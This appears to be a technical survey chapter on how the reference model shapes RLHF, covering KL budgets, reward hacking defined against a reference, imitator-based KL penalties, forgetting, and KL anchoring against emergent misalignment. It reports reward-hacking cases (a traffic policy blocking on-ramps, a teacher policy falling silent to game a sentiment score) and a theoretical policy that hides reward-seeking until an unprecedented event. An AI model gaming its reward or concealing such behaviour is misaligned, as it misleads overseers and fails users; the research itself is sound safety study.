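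The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The useful budget grows only with $\log M$, so ten times as much data supports about 2.3 more nats. In these experiments, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was the reference and wrote all the answers for the comparisons. Another reference would produce answers with a different average reward and spread, so the same budget may not suit it.

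### A KL budget needs a named reference

The policies from the three-answer example show how much the choice of reference can matter. The table gives each policy's divergence from the two possible references, in nats.

| | KL from the SFT model | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0 | 0.59 |
| Policy trained against the SFT model | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Policy trained against the base model | 0.44 | 0.06 |

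Suppose a developer limits drift to 0.1 nats. The policy trained against the SFT model stays within the limit when measured from the SFT model, but reaches five times the limit when measured from the base model. Even before preference tuning, the SFT model itself exceeds the limit when measured from the base model.

Preference tuning also brought this policy closer to the base model, from 0.59 to 0.51 nats, because it undid some of the refusals that SFT had taught. An over-optimisation curve plotted against KL from the base model would therefore start at 0.59 nats and at first move towards lower KL.

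No fixed correction converts one distance into the other, because

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

and the last term depends on the policy's own answers. It is 0.45 for the policy trained against the SFT model and −0.38 for the other one. A developer who has both models can estimate it from samples.

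### Reward hacking relative to a reference

Reward hacking is usually described as scoring well on a proxy while doing badly at the true goal. This is hard to make precise, because training on the exact opposite of the true reward would also produce bad results on the true goal, but nobody would call that reward a proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) solves the problem with a reference policy. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

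In one traffic simulation, the reference policy drives like a human and the true goal is short journey times. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because, among human drivers, faster traffic goes with shorter journey times. A policy trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps stayed stuck.

A change of reference can reverse the verdict. Suppose that in the three-answer example users like correct answers best and would sooner have a chat than a refusal, while the proxy slightly overrates chatting:

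| | Chatty | Correct | Refusal | Average for the base model | Average for the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Proxy reward | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.44 |

A policy that fully optimises the proxy always chats, which earns a true reward of 0.5. This is more than the SFT model's 0.40 but less than the base model's 0.60, so the policy is hacking the reward relative to the base model but not relative to the SFT model.

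The reference model also determines whether the reward counts as a proxy. The correlation here is 0.84 on the SFT model's answers and 0.41 on the base model's. If the reward for correct answers were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the correlation would stay positive for the SFT model but turn slightly negative for the base model, so the reward would no longer meet the definition of a proxy with the base model as the reference.

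Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward. For single answers it reads

$$r\,G \;\ge\; \tilde G - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right]$$

$G$ is the policy's average true reward minus the reference's, divided by the standard deviation of the true reward on the reference's answers. $\tilde G$ is the same quantity for the proxy, whose standard deviation is $\tilde\sigma$, and $r$ is the correlation between the two rewards on those answers. For the policy that always chats, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.096 over the SFT model, close to the true gain of 0.1. With the base model as the reference, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.15, and the true loss is 0.1.

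The bound suggests replacing the KL penalty with $\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. KL grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. An answer 10 nats more probable under the policy than under the reference therefore contributes 10 to the KL average and about 22,000 to the chi-squared average. As a result, the chi-squared version penalizes rare, strange text much more heavily.

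In one experiment, a smaller reward model served as the proxy for training a language model, and a larger one served as the true reward. The SFT model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. Training with a KL penalty gave 16.81, and training with a chi-squared penalty gave 16.94. Scores with the KL penalty had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs, so the 0.13 difference between the penalties could be chance.

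For tasks with many steps, it matters more whether the penalty compares actions or the situations they lead to. In a simulation of insulin dosing, slightly smaller doses barely changed the distribution of actions but eventually pushed blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in actions failed to improve on the reference policy, whereas penalizing differences in the distribution of states and actions cut the reference policy's losses by about a third. A chatbot that gives one answer per prompt doesn't have this problem, but agents that use tools may.

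The definition also assumes that developers keep the same proxy, but they often edit it to remove a bias. In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty shortened a Llama model's answers as intended, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open questions. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a real improvement from a fix that replaces one problem with another, and recommend testing each fix by optimising against it from at least two reference policies.

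### A penalty towards an imitator

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a reference model that is an imitator, trained to predict what trusted people would do. They argue that keeping a policy close to the imitator may not keep it close to what those people would do.

Training an imitator makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{people} \,\|\, \text{imitator})$ small, but safety requires a small $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{people})$. Suppose the people never take some harmful action, and the imitator takes it once in a thousand attempts but otherwise matches them. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\text{people} \,\|\, \text{imitator})$ is about 0.001 nats. A policy that copies the imitator has a KL divergence of 0 from it, but $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{people})$ is infinite because the policy sometimes takes an action the people never take.

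A capable policy could exploit this gap in new situations. An ideal Bayesian imitator, for example, weighs every computer program that might have produced the people's behaviour and favours short ones. Each program that imitates the people well has a variant that does the same until some unprecedented event, then pursues reward. If the variant is $\Delta$ bits longer, it starts with $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. Both programs make identical predictions until the event, so no amount of earlier data can change their relative weights.

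The imitator therefore assigns the reward-seeking behaviour at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the policy does, and the total divergence is at most $\Delta \log 2$ nats. For $\Delta = 30$, the bound is about 21 nats, however long the behaviour continues. More data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

They also tested the idea on a real model. The base version of Mixtral 8x7B wrote a student's side of a conversation, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The same Mixtral model was the reference, and the policy had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

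When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the policy learned to say nothing. The student fell silent too, and the sentiment model gave each empty reply a safe, neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the policy was silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time. A policy within 10 nats can make its conversations at most about 22,000 times as probable as Mixtral does, on a geometric average. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent like this.

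Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had at least as large a share of silences, even though their divergence per token was lower. A per-token KL limit that looks strict can therefore still allow a complete change of behaviour.

The argument is limited because no one can build the ideal imitator, and the experiment doesn't test whether reward-seeking behaviour is simple for a policy in the way the theorem requires. The silent teacher was also a harmless failure that came from a weak reward. Still, the experiment shows that a modest KL budget can allow behaviour that people would hardly ever show.

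As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible model of the people. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, the reference never gives an action more probability than the people would, so a policy within $b$ nats of the reference is also within $b$ nats of the people. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the policy asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a language model. A policy that keeps to what people might do may also give up some superhuman ability.

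Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty would at least penalise the switch to strange behaviour more heavily. The chi-squared divergence is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}} - 1$, so its square root is at least 22,000 when the KL divergence is 20 nats. But the penalty would still measure distance from the imitator, so it could not correct an imitator that gives harmful actions too much probability. Neither paper tested this combination.

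### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Training on a new task can erase older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings and tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved far more of the older skills.

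Forgetting rose with the divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$ on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

A quadratic curve in this quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% in a small network trained on images. Lambert's textbook quotes the higher figure, which overstates how well the relationship holds for language models.

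The image experiment does give good evidence about the cause. The network had to label handwritten digits as even or odd, and any digit of the same parity counted as a correct label. This left many equally correct ways to label the images, and Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the one closest to the original network's behaviour. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from staying near the starting model, which it does because it learns from answers the model already gives.

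Shenfeld and colleagues call $\pi_0$ the base model, but Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct had already gone through instruction and preference tuning. Divergence from the pretrained Qwen model would be a different number, and they didn't test whether it predicts forgetting. Their measure also puts the two models in the opposite order from the KL penalty, so it rises most when the policy stops giving answers the original would have given. That seems appropriate for forgetting, although the usual order did nearly as well in the image experiment, explaining 93% of the variation.

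Other studies find a weaker link between KL and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less and stays closer to the starting model, but the correlation across its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52. *GFT* (2026) also reports that SFT moved a small mathematics model furthest from its starting point and caused the largest losses on other reasoning tests.

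Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a counterexample with the same Qwen model. Their reinforcement-learning policy had a larger KL divergence than their SFT model but kept more of its older skills. It also preserved 68% of the attention heads that the original model used for the task, while the SFT model preserved 52%. They suggest that preserving these internal mechanisms matters more than preserving the output probabilities.

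This result doesn't directly refute *RL's Razor*, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the older tasks rather than the new one. They also started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so they compared SFT alone with SFT followed by more training. They tested only one model, so the result mainly shows that papers using KL to study forgetting need to name the prompts they measured it on as well as the reference model.

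### Anchoring later fine-tuning to a safe model

Fine-tuning can also erode safety training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned several models on school mathematics and found that scores for safety and helpfulness both fell as the policy moved away from the model as it was before fine-tuning, though larger models lost less. Helpfulness dropped consistently once that distance reached about 0.3 nats per token, or 60 nats over a 200-token answer.

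Emergent misalignment is a more alarming case. Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated questions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty towards the original, safety-tuned model prevents this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 5,400 examples of subtly harmful answers in each of four fields, adding 0.1 times the KL divergence to the loss. A judge model then rated answers to general questions and to new questions from the training field.

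Their other main defence mixes in 5% ordinary, helpful examples. It scores examples by how much more probable their answers are per token under an aligned model than under deliberately misaligned ones, and picks those with high scores. This score is closely related to an implicit reward with the misaligned models as the reference. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training data | General, no defence | General, KL penalty | General, selected examples | Same field, no defence | Same field, KL penalty | Same field, selected examples |
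|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The KL penalty reduced general misalignment by more than 90% in every field and made the answers more coherent. But it also hindered the model's learning of the training task. That task was harmful in this case, though a customer might have a legitimate reason to teach a model something far from its usual behaviour.

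Kaczér and colleagues tested this with algebra problems in which the arithmetic symbols had swapped meanings. Models given ordinary fine-tuning solved 30% to 38% of these problems, while those fine-tuned with the penalty solved at most 1%. But the penalty raised accuracy from 41.6% to 44.6% on questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of. A plausible explanation for the algebra result is that the original model gives very low probability to answers under the swapped rules, so the penalty for learning them is large. All the misalignment scores come from single runs.

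A penalty on selected tokens might protect safety with less loss elsewhere. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) proposes one that applies only to safety-related tokens and leaves the rest of the answer free to change.

These defences depend on the reference model being safe. A penalty for diverging from the pretrained base model would pull the policy away from the safety training the developer wants to preserve.

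### Win rates and the choice of opponent

The opponent in a win-rate test may be the same model as the training reference, but it has a different role. Changing the opponent can change which of two policies appears better, but it does not change the policies or their implicit rewards.

Under the Bradley-Terry model with one quality score per model, this can't happen, because a stronger model has a higher win rate against every opponent. Real judges are less consistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on AlpacaEval and looked for cycles in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4% to 8% of instructions produced a cycle, and the rate was highest when the three models were of similar quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, 21% to 23% did. The cycles came partly from the judge favoring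 an answer for its position in the prompt, but some remained even where the order made no difference.

Xu and colleagues then used each of the 20 models in turn as the opponent and ranked all the models by their win rates. Only 20% of the models held the same position in all 20 rankings, and an average of 61% held the same position in any two. This is a strict standard, since a tiny difference can swap two neighbouring models. Averaged over all instructions, the judge's preferences produced no complete cycles, but there were smaller inconsistencies. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, but won 72% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4o won 68%.

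Rankings can depend on the opponent even when the judge is perfectly consistent on each prompt. Suppose a test has two prompts, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the chance of winning each. Model A has quality scores of 4 and 0 on the two prompts, while model B scores 1.5 on both. Against an opponent that scores 0 on both, A wins 74% on average and B wins 82%. Against one that scores 4 on both, A wins 26% and B only 8%. The ranking reverses because steady, moderate quality is usually enough to beat a weak opponent, but only an excellent answer has a good chance against a strong one. This may explain some of the changes in rank that Xu and colleagues observed.

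The AlpacaEval results on DPO with different references come from comparisons against a fixed, strong GPT-4 opponent, so a policy that does better there might not beat its rival in a direct comparison. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results. With a correction for answer length, this method raised the rank correlation with human votes in Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. Adding one model to a list of 20 would normally take 20 more sets of comparisons, but choosing opponents of similar strength at each step reduces that to about five with almost no loss of accuracy.
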